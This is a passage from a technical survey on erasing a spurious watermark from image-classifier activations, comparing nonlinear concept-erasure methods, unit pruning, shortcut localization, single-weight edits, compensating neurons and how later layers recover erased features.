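Here ∇f(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. The method then trains a new probe on the moved activations and repeats. The step is the same projection that INLP uses if f is linear, but only approximates a move to the boundary if f is curved. For instance, with f(x) = x² − 2.47, the step moves an activation from 3 to 1.91, while the boundary is at 1.57.

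Iskander and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors of words with a male or female bias. After each edit, they trained a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear one to predict the bias. Both classifiers were right every time on the unedited vectors.

| Edit | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE (another linear method) | 53.8% | 92.5% |
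| Kernel erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

All four methods did about equally well against the linear classifier. IGBP did much better than the others against the nonlinear classifier, but it still left a good deal of information behind. That classifier was of a different type from the probes IGBP trained against.

### Matching whole distributions

No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can detect a feature from the edited activations if they have the same distribution with and without the feature. Three recent methods are designed to match these distributions directly.

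*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which still edits by orthogonal projection. The developer chooses how many directions to keep, and the method searches for the projection that brings the two groups' distributions closest together. It measures their difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the groups' averages in a kernel's feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The search alone tends to leave some of a strong linear signal, so a variant first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

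A projection can only keep or delete a direction, so removing a nonlinear encoding also removes any other information in the deleted directions. In the variance example, LEOPARD would have to delete x, and if ten coordinates behaved the same way, it would have to delete all ten. A nonlinear edit could instead replace x with its sign, which is positive half the time in both groups. This would remove the watermark information and keep any information the sign carries about the object.

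*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that kernel erasure fell short because a linear projection in the kernel's feature space blocks only linear probes in that space. A probe that applies another nonlinear step there may still recover the erased feature. The paper's method, Obliviator, uses nonlinear edits to try to make the feature undetectable even after a further kernel map.

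In each round, Obliviator first trains a small network to transform the activations so that they depend less on the unwanted feature, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the feature are independent. The training also rewards dependence on the original activations and, if the developer has them, on the task labels. Obliviator then computes functions of the transformed activations that carry as much of the wanted information as possible and have no covariance with the unwanted feature. The next round takes the values of these functions as input.

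*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder compresses an activation into a code of 512 numbers. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the activation from this code and the feature's label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the label. The code then serves as the edited activation.

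Researchers have used all three methods to try to erase gender from BERT's activations while keeping profession. They tested them on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. The table gives the accuracy of newly trained nonlinear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first three rows and Simai and colleagues measured the others, so the probes and data splits differ somewhat.

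| Edit | Gender | Majority guess for gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 53.5% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 directions | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 directions | 54.1% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | 53.7% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | 53.7% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | 54.7% | 53.7% | 72.3% |

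All three bring the accuracy of predicting gender close to that of guessing the majority class, and they differ mostly in how much other information they destroy. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried to erase dialect from activations for tweets in African-American or Standard American English. LEOPARD kept only 15 directions, but a probe could still predict dialect with 57.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lowered this to 53.7% and kept more information about the tweets' sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to the limits of linear projection.

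None of the methods guarantees that the feature is gone. LEOPARD's variant with LEACE gives linear guardedness on the pictures or texts used to fit it, but for nonlinear probes it offers only a small measured discrepancy. Akbari and colleagues say that a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Obliviator brought the best of ten probes close to chance on all three of their text datasets, where the best earlier methods had stopped 8 to 14 points above it. A simplified version with a single training step did just as well against a neural network probe, but a support vector machine still scored about 80%.

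Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the label, then no reader can find the feature in the code, and the code keeps everything else. Training may not meet these conditions. The researchers tested whether their codes were independent of dialect on two datasets of tweets, using 20 samples of each size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected any dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20 samples on one dataset and 10 on the other, when about one false alarm in 20 would be expected by chance. The codes still depended on dialect, though far less than the original activations, where the test detected dependence every time.

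### Small steps among natural activations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, add a constraint to the idea behind IGBP. They assume that the activations of real inputs fill only a thin, curved region of the space, and that an edit which leaves this region damages other features. MANCE trains a nonlinear probe and computes its gradient at each activation. It then finds the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. It limits each step to a set fraction of the average distance to these neighbors. After every eight rounds of steps, MANCE trains a new probe.

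The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. In the variance example, this deletion would remove x. If ten coordinates behaved like x, it would remove only two of them, and a classifier using the other eight would still be right 98.2% of the time. The later steps would therefore have to remove most of the group information.

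The researchers compared methods by how far a new probe scored above the majority guess. They counted only edits that lowered accuracy on a second feature, which they wanted to keep, by no more than a fixed amount. Their language tests covered 13 models and three features: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. With the limit set at 3 points, the probe scored on average 18.6 points above the majority guess after LEACE, 9.4 after IGBP, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after MANCE++. MANCE++ met the limit in 37 of the 39 cases.

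These zeros make the methods look somewhat better than they are. For each method that works in rounds, the researchers used the test data to pick the round in which the probe came closest to chance. The probe was also a small neural network, the kind of model that MANCE trains against. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under one probe protocol, not as a guarantee.

Belrose and colleagues suggest that linear erasure may be enough. In the same tests, it was enough for sycophancy, where MANCE had nothing left to remove, but clearly not for gender. Because the result depends on the feature, a developer has to check the specific artifact.

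A developer who wants to keep the existing classifier head also needs edited activations of the size the head expects. MANCE changes activations in place, so the head can use them directly. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different length. The code of Simai and colleagues has 512 entries whatever the layer's size, but a developer could use their decoder, with the label set to "clean", to turn every picture's code into an activation of the original size. If the code contains no trace of the watermark, the decoded activation won't contain any either.

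### The cost of full independence

Removing all information about an artifact can also remove information about the class. In the carton test set, 96% of the watermarked pictures and 4% of the clean ones show cartons. If an edit makes the activations fully independent of the watermark over this set, the head must predict "carton" at the same rate p for both groups. It is then wrong on at least |0.96 − p| of the watermarked pictures and |p − 0.04| of the clean ones. The two groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 46% for any p, and no head can classify more than 54% of the set correctly, however well the original network recognized cartons.

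Akbari and colleagues observed the same kind of accuracy loss in tweets. They erased dialect information until a probe could predict dialect with only 55% accuracy. When each dialect was equally common among happy and sad tweets, a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

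The theorem of Simai and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the unwanted feature is independent of everything worth keeping. They acknowledge that without this independence, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. In the training data, the assumption fails for an artifact. Developers can restore independence by pasting the watermark at random onto pictures of every class and fitting the edit on those pictures. They can also match the distributions separately within each class, as the within-class edits described earlier do for the means.

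### Evidence from images

Most of the evidence on nonlinear erasure comes from gender or dialect in text, and neither is much like a watermark. Avitan and colleagues also ran their comparison on image activations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, erasing each of 40 facial attributes in the CelebA photographs. Linear erasure left less information behind than in the language tests. After LEACE or INLP, a nonlinear probe scored on average 4 to 7 points above the majority guess, and after MANCE++ the margin was close to zero. Each test used only 1,200 pictures for training and 300 for testing, so a probe with more data might have found more, and the accuracy for any single attribute has a standard error of up to 2.9 points.

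In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) study image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. They intervene during training rather than repairing a trained network. For each class, they compute the mean activation of images with the artifact and of images without it, then add the squared distance between the two means to the training loss. This penalty pushes the two means in each class toward equality.

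Their main test uses CelebA, again with hair color as the class and sex as the correlated attribute. They first trained a network with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, and the network reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. Then they froze the layers below the head and trained a new head on the original, biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, and a probe predicted the person's sex with 92.5% accuracy. When they added the penalty to the first stage, worst-group accuracy with the new head was 64.1% and the probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%.

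The penalty made the shortcut harder to relearn, but the attribute was still readable. Part of the 72.2% may not come from a nonlinear encoding, because the penalty only shrinks the difference between the means and a probe can also guess sex from hair color. Deng and colleagues don't claim erasure, writing that "equal centroids do not imply equal feature distributions or attribute erasure", where a centroid is a group's mean activation. If the variance example held within every class, their penalty would already be zero.

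They also trained ImageNet classifiers on images with a synthetic watermark. The penalty raised accuracy by 23.0 points when the watermark no longer appeared with the same classes as in training. This test is the closest of these to the carton case, but it measures only the classifier's predictions.

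## Pruning units when the signal is spread out or has backups

Unlike projection, which can delete any direction in a layer, unit pruning can delete only coordinate axes. How well pruning works therefore depends on how many units carry the watermark and how later layers respond when some of those units are removed.

### A watermark spread over 512 units

Suppose a layer has 512 units, and a watermark raises the average output of every unit by the same amount, about 0.177 of the unit's standard deviation. Half the pictures have the watermark. Everything else in the pictures acts as normally distributed noise that is independent from unit to unit and has the same variance with and without the watermark. A probe that reads a single unit is right 53.5% of the time. The best linear probe adds up the outputs of all 512 units, so much of the noise cancels, and it is right 97.7% of the time.

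If n units are left after pruning, a refitted probe has an accuracy of

Φ(2√(n/512))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Because of the square root, accuracy falls slowly at first:

| Units pruned | Units left | Accuracy of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 97.7% |
| 50 | 462 | 97.1% |
| 256 | 256 | 92.1% |
| 460 | 52 | 73.8% |
| 504 | 8 | 59.9% |

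Pruning 50 units, almost a tenth of the layer, lowers the probe's accuracy by 0.6 points. Bringing it below 60% requires pruning 504 units, which also destroys nearly everything else in the layer. Mean projection would remove the same watermark completely by deleting a single direction.

Choosing the units carefully doesn't help here. Bykov and colleagues score each unit by the probability that a watermarked picture gives it a higher output than a clean one, and that probability is 0.55 for every unit in this layer. With 100 pictures of each kind, an estimated score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

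These figures depend on the assumptions. A nonlinear probe couldn't do better than the linear one here, but it could if the watermark also changed the variances, as in the earlier example.

Pruning works much better if a few units carry most of the signal. Suppose the full layer again gives 97.7%, but ten units account for 90% of the squared distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, and the other 502 share the rest equally. Pruning those ten lowers a refitted probe's accuracy to 73.6%, but getting it below 60% would require pruning another 422. Pruning ten units would get it below 60% only if they accounted for at least 98.4% of the squared distance.

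Shared noise makes pruning less effective. In a real layer, many units respond to the same objects, so their noise is partly the same. Suppose each unit's noise has an independent part with variance 1 and a part with variance 0.1 that is identical in all units, and the watermark's shift is large enough for the full layer to give 97.7% accuracy again. Adding up units can't cancel the shared part, so each extra unit contributes little. Reading a single unit gives the correct answer 72.9% of the time, so a developer could prune 511 of the 512 units and leave the watermark about as readable as it was after pruning ten in the previous case.

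### Which blocks contribute to a shortcut

Shortcuts in trained image networks are also spread over many layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each block of layers contributes to a shortcut. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the artifact was a handwritten digit they blended into the upper-left corner of each picture as a watermark. In Waterbirds it was the background, and in CelebA, where the class was hair color, it was gender.

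Each dataset had a clean version, in which the artifact was unrelated to the class, and a skewed version, in which either 15 out of 16 or 127 out of 128 clean pictures were replaced with ones whose artifact matched the class. The networks trained were three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and one vision transformer (DeiT-Ti). Each was divided into six blocks, starting with the initial convolution and ending with the final linear layer. The results below are for networks pretrained on ImageNet and for the stronger skew (127 out of 128).

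The researchers measured the shortcut by the extra errors it caused on clean test images. With a strongly visible watermark, VGG-11's error rate rose from 7.2% after clean training to 52.4% after skewed training. ConvNeXt-T's rose from 1.9% to 11.6%.

To attribute these extra errors to particular blocks, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data. They trained each hybrid alongside a clean network that started from the same initial weights. At each step, the clean network learns from a clean batch and the hybrid learns from the skewed version of that batch. The algorithm then copies the clean blocks from the clean network into the hybrid, so only the hybrid's other blocks learn from skewed data. All blocks get the same amount of training, and the skewed blocks can adapt gradually to their clean neighbors, which they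 couldn't do if two finished networks were spliced together. A second set of hybrids reverses the roles, starting from a skewed network and training some of its blocks on clean data.

They define a block's *encoding* as the share of the extra errors that disappears when that block learns from clean data and all others learn from skewed data. Its *forgetting* is the share that appears when that block learns from skewed data and all others learn from clean data. Despite its name, encoding measures accuracy on clean pictures, without a probe.

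No single block fully accounted for the shortcut. With the strong watermark, the largest encoding share of any block was 76% in ConvNeXt-T, 66% in ResNet-18, 53% in VGG-11 and 49% in DeiT-Ti. The six blocks' encoding shares added up to between 136% and 151% in three of the networks and to 108% in VGG-11, where the excess over 100% was not statistically significant. The forgetting shares added up to only 3% to 21%.

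Sums like these arise when blocks have to work together. Suppose a shortcut needs one block to detect the watermark and another to link it to the classes. Training either block on clean data removes the whole shortcut, so each has an encoding of 100% and the encodings sum to 200%. Training only one of them on skewed data creates no shortcut, so each has a forgetting of 0%.

To get shares that do add up, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the first block on clean data, then the first two, then the first three, and recorded how much each additional block reduced the extra errors. Rounded to whole percentages, the shares were:

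| Artifact | Network | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | DeiT-Ti | 1% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| | VGG-11 | −1% | 2% | 18% | 72% | 9% | 0% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −2% | 7% | 25% | 68% | 3% | 0% |
| Gender | DeiT-Ti | 2% | 5% | 9% | 19% | 59% | 7% |
| | ResNet-18 | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
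| | VGG-11 | 4% | 2% | 7% | 28% | 60% | 0% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −1% | 3% | 3% | 18% | 59% | 18% |

The networks encode the watermark earlier than gender. In the vision transformer, 80% of the watermark's encoding comes from the second and third blocks, while in all four networks about 60% of gender's encoding comes from the fifth. Waterbirds backgrounds fall in between. The dataset explained 45.7% of the variation in where encoding happened, and the architecture explained 26.3%. So a developer can't use a result about gender in one network to predict where a different network encodes a watermark.

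For VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-T, the watermark rows look fairly concentrated, with about 70% in the fourth block. But a block contains thousands or millions of weights, so these shares don't show how many units inside it carry the watermark. They also describe where training creates the shortcut, not where pruning can interrupt it. VGG-11 has no skip connections, so the watermark has to pass through every block to reach the output. A mask after any block could stop it, whatever that block's share, if the mask covered all the units that carry the watermark.

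### Critical neurons and single-weight edits

Some researchers have changed a network's behavior on shortcut datasets by editing very few units or weights. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and looked for channels that matter for the minority groups, the birds on the unusual background. For each of the four groups, they computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to each channel's weights. They then zeroed the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients and measured training accuracy again.

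Accuracy on the minority groups changed by up to 11.96 points, nearly always downward, while accuracy on the majority groups changed by at most 2.15 points. Replacing the channels' weights with small random numbers had similar effects. You et al. conclude that a few critical neurons memorize the pictures from the minority groups.

A difference in accuracy alone would be weak evidence for special neurons. Before pruning, the network correctly classified 97% of the majority training pictures but only 48% and 70% of those in the two minority groups, so many more minority pictures were close to the decision boundary. If each group's scores are normally distributed, lowering them all by 0.3 standard deviations reduces an accuracy of 47.8% by 11.7 points and an accuracy of 97.3% by 2.5. Equal damage to every group could therefore produce about the same gap. However, You and colleagues also report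 that accuracy on minority test pictures stayed relatively stable. General damage should have lowered it too, so this supports their view that the channels store something specific to the training pictures.

Unlike watermark detectors, however, these critical neurons hold exceptions to the shortcut, so a developer would not want to prune them. They help a network that relies on the background classify some of the minority pictures correctly, and pruning them lowers accuracy on the worst groups. You et al. improved worst-group test accuracy by 9 to 24 points with a different procedure. They repeatedly made a pruned copy of the network, with 0.01% of the neurons masked, and trained the full network to produce the same features as the copy. This changes weights throughout the network, so the gains are not evidence that three channels held the shortcut.

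In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) make an even smaller change, editing one weight per class in the last layer of a trained ResNet-50. To find that weight, they copy the network, freeze everything below the last layer, and train the copy's last layer to recognize the artifact itself, such as a land or water background. They then score each connection in this layer by its activations and gradients, and use the scores to choose the matching weight to edit in the original network.

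If w is the list of weights for a class and wⱼ is the chosen one, its full replacement is

−(|w|² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

This puts the new decision boundary at right angles to the old one, in the space of the activations and the class score. In practice, Hakemi and colleagues move the weight only part of the way, and search for the fraction that best balances worst-group and average accuracy. They report fractions of 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA. The method needs no group labels for the original training data, but the search requires the accuracy of each group.

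Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with misleading surroundings, it rose from 62.1% to 78.3%.

The edit could have worked even if the shortcut did not run mainly through the edited connection, because the formula can give that connection a large negative weight. Suppose the chosen weight is 0.1 and the squares of the class's other weights sum to 1. The full replacement is then −20, and moving 13% of the way there gives a weight of about −2.5. Cutting the connection would set the weight to 0, which is only half a percent of the way. If the unit's output is 2 higher on watermarked pictures, the new weight lowers the class score by about 5 on those pictures. This can offset watermark evidence that arrives through dozens of other connections that the edit leaves unchanged.

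An older paper, *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), extracted subnetworks from trained image classifiers, and these relied less on the shortcut than the full networks did. The method removed connections throughout the network, though, so the result does not imply that the shortcut depended on just a few units.

### Relying on few units while storing information in many

These results are consistent with the 512-unit example if the network relies on a few units while many others also carry the information. Suppose that, in the version with ten strong units, the head reads the watermark only from those ten. Pruning them removes the shortcut, because the output no longer depends on the watermark. But a probe refitted on the 502 weak units is still right 73.6% of the time.

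The single-weight edit shows most clearly that a network can rely less on artifact information without losing it. Hakemi and colleagues change nothing below the last layer, so every activation there stays the same. Any probe of those activations, linear or nonlinear, must therefore detect the background as easily as before the edit, even though worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 18 points higher. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments are consistent with this. They trained the first five blocks of a network on skewed data, in which the watermark almost always matched the class, and only the final linear layer on clean data. This removed between 76% and 81% of the watermark's extra errors.

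The other half of the explanation, that the network relies on only a few units, holds in some cases and fails in others, and researchers have found both in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models classify statements as true or false. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron out of more than 450,000 of the kind studied accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. In each of the other three models, two neurons together accounted for 54% to 57%. Almost half of the preference in each model did not depend on these neurons.

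Other behaviors involve more neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it takes a circuit of about 100 neurons to control whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. If the number of neurons behind a classifier's use of a watermark is closer to that of subject-verb agreement than to that of the true/false verdict, pruning three units will leave much of the shortcut in place.

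### One job per neuron does not mean one neuron per feature

Several publications from late 2026 argue that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers were largely mistaken in thinking that networks have more features than neurons and so store unrelated features in the same neuron. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

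Even when each neuron responds to only one thing, many neurons can respond to the same thing, so finding one watermark neuron and switching it off may not be enough. In the 512-unit layer, every unit could respond to the watermark and nothing else, and a developer would still have to prune 504 of them.

Cammarata's work gives a reason to expect many neurons per feature in large networks. It compared versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, which was replaced in larger networks by many neurons for specific cars. If watermarks follow the same pattern, a large classifier might have separate neurons for Chinese characters, Latin letters and logos. Each would be easy to describe, and a watermark could activate several at once. Pruning the neuron for Chinese characters might leave neurons for thin strokes or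 semitransparent overlays, which could be enough to recognize the same watermark.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this combination of clear neurons and distributed information when studying factual knowledge in language models. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what each neuron adds to the model's running sum of block outputs. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Yet they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

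Clean neurons would reduce the damage from pruning, but not the number of units to prune. A developer can switch off all 504 units without losing anything else if they respond only to the watermark, but doing so ruins the classifier if each unit also helps to recognize cartons.

The claim that each neuron has one function is limited to strong activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have a small number of functions when they fire strongly, but add that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

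This result matters for pruning because a probe can read weak activations that the model barely needs. Tigges and colleagues measured the model's loss, which doesn't show how much information the weak activations contain. If many of them shift slightly when a watermark is present, they could make the watermark readable, like the 502 weak units in the example above, even though the classifier barely uses them.

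Strong activations may also be numerous. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open language models, counting the neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. These counts cover everything a model does with a token, so any one feature uses fewer neurons. They suggest that a sparser network can still use more neurons in total, which gives a developer more candidates to search.

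### Backups and counterweights

Pruning can also have a smaller effect than expected because other units compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues switched off layers in a language model while it recalled facts. Later layers then changed their contributions and partly made up for the loss. At middle layers, this restored about 70% of the lost effect. The study also found late layers that lowered the score of the model's most likely answer even in the intact model.

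Ahmad and colleagues propose that a network can appear to repair itself through a simpler mechanism than detecting damage and bringing in a replacement. Suppose a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts part of an earlier neuron's signal. When a researcher deletes the earlier neuron, the counterweight follows the same rule as before but has nothing left to subtract, so its opposition disappears.

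Deletion can't distinguish these mechanisms because it only compares the intact model with one altered version. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they adjusted the one or two core neurons that account for over half of the verdict. Their dose, λ, is 1 when a core neuron has its normal value and −1 when it has its value for the partner statement. At λ = 0, the neuron is set midway between those two values. This midpoint is the same for both statements, so the neuron no longer helps tell them apart.

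At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the correct verdict. They gave that neuron the value it would take for the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution E was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A neuron with a negative slope γ counteracts the signal, and one with a positive slope passes it on. The intercept, own, is the neuron's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict.

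The researchers tested 81 later neurons and other weight directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. All 81 were linked to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the models. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range of a neuron's contribution. A neuron that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some threshold would have followed a bent line.

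The fixed weights also partly predicted which neurons would respond. The slope tended to be steeper when the direction a core neuron writes to more closely matched the direction a later neuron reads from, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. One would expect this if the opposition is built into the intact network.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small, an older language model in which researchers first described backup components. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Seven of the ten attention heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

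Deleting a neuron applies an arbitrary dose on this scale. If a neuron outputs 5 for one statement and 1 for its partner, the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero then gives the first statement a dose of −1.5, beyond the partner's value at −1. The same deletion would give another pair of statements a different dose. Studies that delete components therefore mix weak and strong interventions, which may be one reason their estimates of repair are so noisy.

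For a developer who has pruned a watermark unit, the two accounts can lead to very different outcomes, even when the pruning seems to have had the same effect. Suppose that the unit by itself adds 10 to the "carton" score of watermarked pictures and nothing to that of clean ones. After pruning, the score of watermarked pictures falls by only 3, so 70% of the loss appears to have been restored. At least three arrangements of a later unit could produce this result:

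| Later unit | Watermark's effect on the score before pruning | Effect after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 7 when the pruned unit is active | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 |
| Stays silent, but adds 7 for a watermark if the pruned unit is off | 10 | 7 |
| Subtracts 7 when the pruned unit is active, and adds 7 for a watermark it detects through other units | 10 − 7 + 7 = 10 | 7 |

In the first row, pruning has broken the shortcut completely. The score fell by only 3 because the watermark had never raised it by more than 3. In the second row, there is a real backup, and most of the shortcut survives.

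The third row is also a counterweight, since the later unit follows the same fixed rule before and after pruning, but the result is as bad for the developer as with a backup. In the formula, this unit has a positive intercept because it receives watermark information through a route that bypasses the pruned unit. So even if Ahmad and colleagues are right that networks do not react to damage, a pruned watermark could still influence the output. Both bad cases require some other unit to have carried the watermark past the mask. If the pruned units had been its only carriers, no later unit could add 7 for watermarked pictures alone.

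The fall in the score is 3 in every row, so the developer needs other tests to tell the rows apart. Comparing the same pictures with and without the watermark after pruning separates the first row from the other two. To tell the second row from the third, the developer can reduce the unit's output in steps, for instance with the multiplier 1 − α that Wang and colleagues use. The counterweight in the third row responds in proportion from the first step, while a backup with a threshold does nothing until the output is low enough. A backup without a threshold could also respond in proportion. In that case, the developer can raise the pruned unit's output on clean pictures, where a counterweight would subtract from the score and a backup that needs a watermark would stay inactive.

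All measurements of counterweights come from language models, and the straight-line rule comes mostly from a single true/false task. The response flattened out beyond a dose of −1, so even there the rule covers only moderate changes. It may not hold for watermark units in image classifiers, where pruning sets a unit to zero regardless of its usual range.

Where the developer prunes also matters, because either kind of compensation needs a later layer that can respond. Bykov and colleagues prune units in the last feature layer, directly below a linear head, so no later hidden unit can act as a backup or a counterweight. If the head's weights stay fixed, each unit contributes its output times one weight to a class score, and pruning the unit removes exactly that amount. Any remaining watermark effect must come from other units in the same layer.

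## How later layers and skip connections bring the artifact back

Later layers can recover an artifact after an edit, which is called *re-derivation*. A probe may fail to detect the artifact at the edited layer but detect it easily a few layers later. This can't happen when the edit is directly below a linear head, because no hidden layers follow it.

Later layers can't create information about a watermark, so they can recover it only from a trace that the edit missed. That trace may be in a nonlinear form, in a copy that bypasses the edit, at positions the edit didn't cover, or in other features that the watermark changes.

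### A difference in spread becomes a difference in means

In the earlier variance example, a coordinate x follows N(0, 1) on clean pictures and N(0, 9) on watermarked ones, so the layer is linearly guarded. If the next layer has one unit that computes ReLU(x) and another that computes ReLU(−x), their sum is |x|, which has a mean of 0.80 on clean pictures and 2.39 on watermarked ones. A linear probe on these two units can detect the watermark as well as any nonlinear rule applied to x.

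A single unit is enough to bring the difference back, since ReLU(x) averages 0.40 on clean pictures and 1.20 on watermarked ones. Any unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) with a nonzero weight a has a higher average on the watermarked pictures, although the difference may be small if the unit rarely fires. This happens because ReLU is convex, so its average rises when a normally distributed input spreads out around the same mean. Linear guardedness at one layer is therefore weak evidence of linear guardedness at the next.

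Normalization can have the same effect. Many networks rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a block. Suppose the activation is (x, 1), where x has the same mean on clean and watermarked pictures. The second entry is always 1, so it carries no information about the watermark. When the network divides the activation by its length, the second entry becomes 1/√(x² + 1), which averages 0.79 on clean pictures and 0.51 on watermarked ones.

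### Copies that go around the edit

A block with a skip connection passes on h + F(h). Suppose the developer projects the concept direction v out of the branch F only. Writing P for the projection, the component along v that reaches the next block is

(h + PF(h))·v = h·v

The edit doesn't change the copy in h. If the watermark raises h·v by 5 and F would have added another 2, the edit only reduces the difference from 7 to 5.

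Projecting the sum is better because the result, u = P(h + F(h)), has zero component along v for every picture. But the next block, G, outputs u + G(u), whose component along v is G(u)·v, and the projection doesn't limit that value. If G can detect the watermark from any trace that remains in u, it can add a watermark signal back along v, the direction the head learned to use.

Image networks also keep separate activations for separate parts of the picture. Suppose a layer has a 14 × 14 map of positions and the watermark covers two full rows, or 28 positions. After one 3 × 3 convolution, which combines each position with its immediate neighbors, the rows above and below respond to the watermark as well. An edit restricted to the original 28 positions misses the 28 new ones, and the next convolution carries their signal back into the edited rows. A vision transformer cuts the picture into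 patches and keeps one activation, or token, for each. The watermark can spread faster there because each attention layer can combine information from all the tokens, so a single unedited token can pass the watermark to all the others in one layer.

Projecting v out at every position may not be enough if the developer computed v from the map's average. For example, a map might have two positions and two channels, with zeros everywhere for clean pictures. The watermark adds (1, 0) at the left position and (0, 1) at the right, so the average shift is (0.5, 0.5) and v = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting v out at both positions leaves (0.5, −0.5) on the left and (−0.5, 0.5) on the right. These average to zero, so a probe of the averaged map can't detect the watermark. But a channel in the next layer that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) outputs 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so its average is 0.5 for watermarked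 pictures and 0 for clean ones.

### Recomputing the artifact from related features

A watermark may change a picture in several ways at once, adding thin strokes, a gray overlay and a row of evenly spaced shapes. If an edit deletes only the response to Chinese characters, a later layer can still detect the watermark from the strokes and the overlay. Pruning and single-probe projection are especially prone to this failure because they often remove one indicator and leave others. An edit that equalizes the mean of the whole activation between images with and without the watermark removes the linear signal from all the indicators, so a later layer would need a nonlinear combination of them to detect the watermark.

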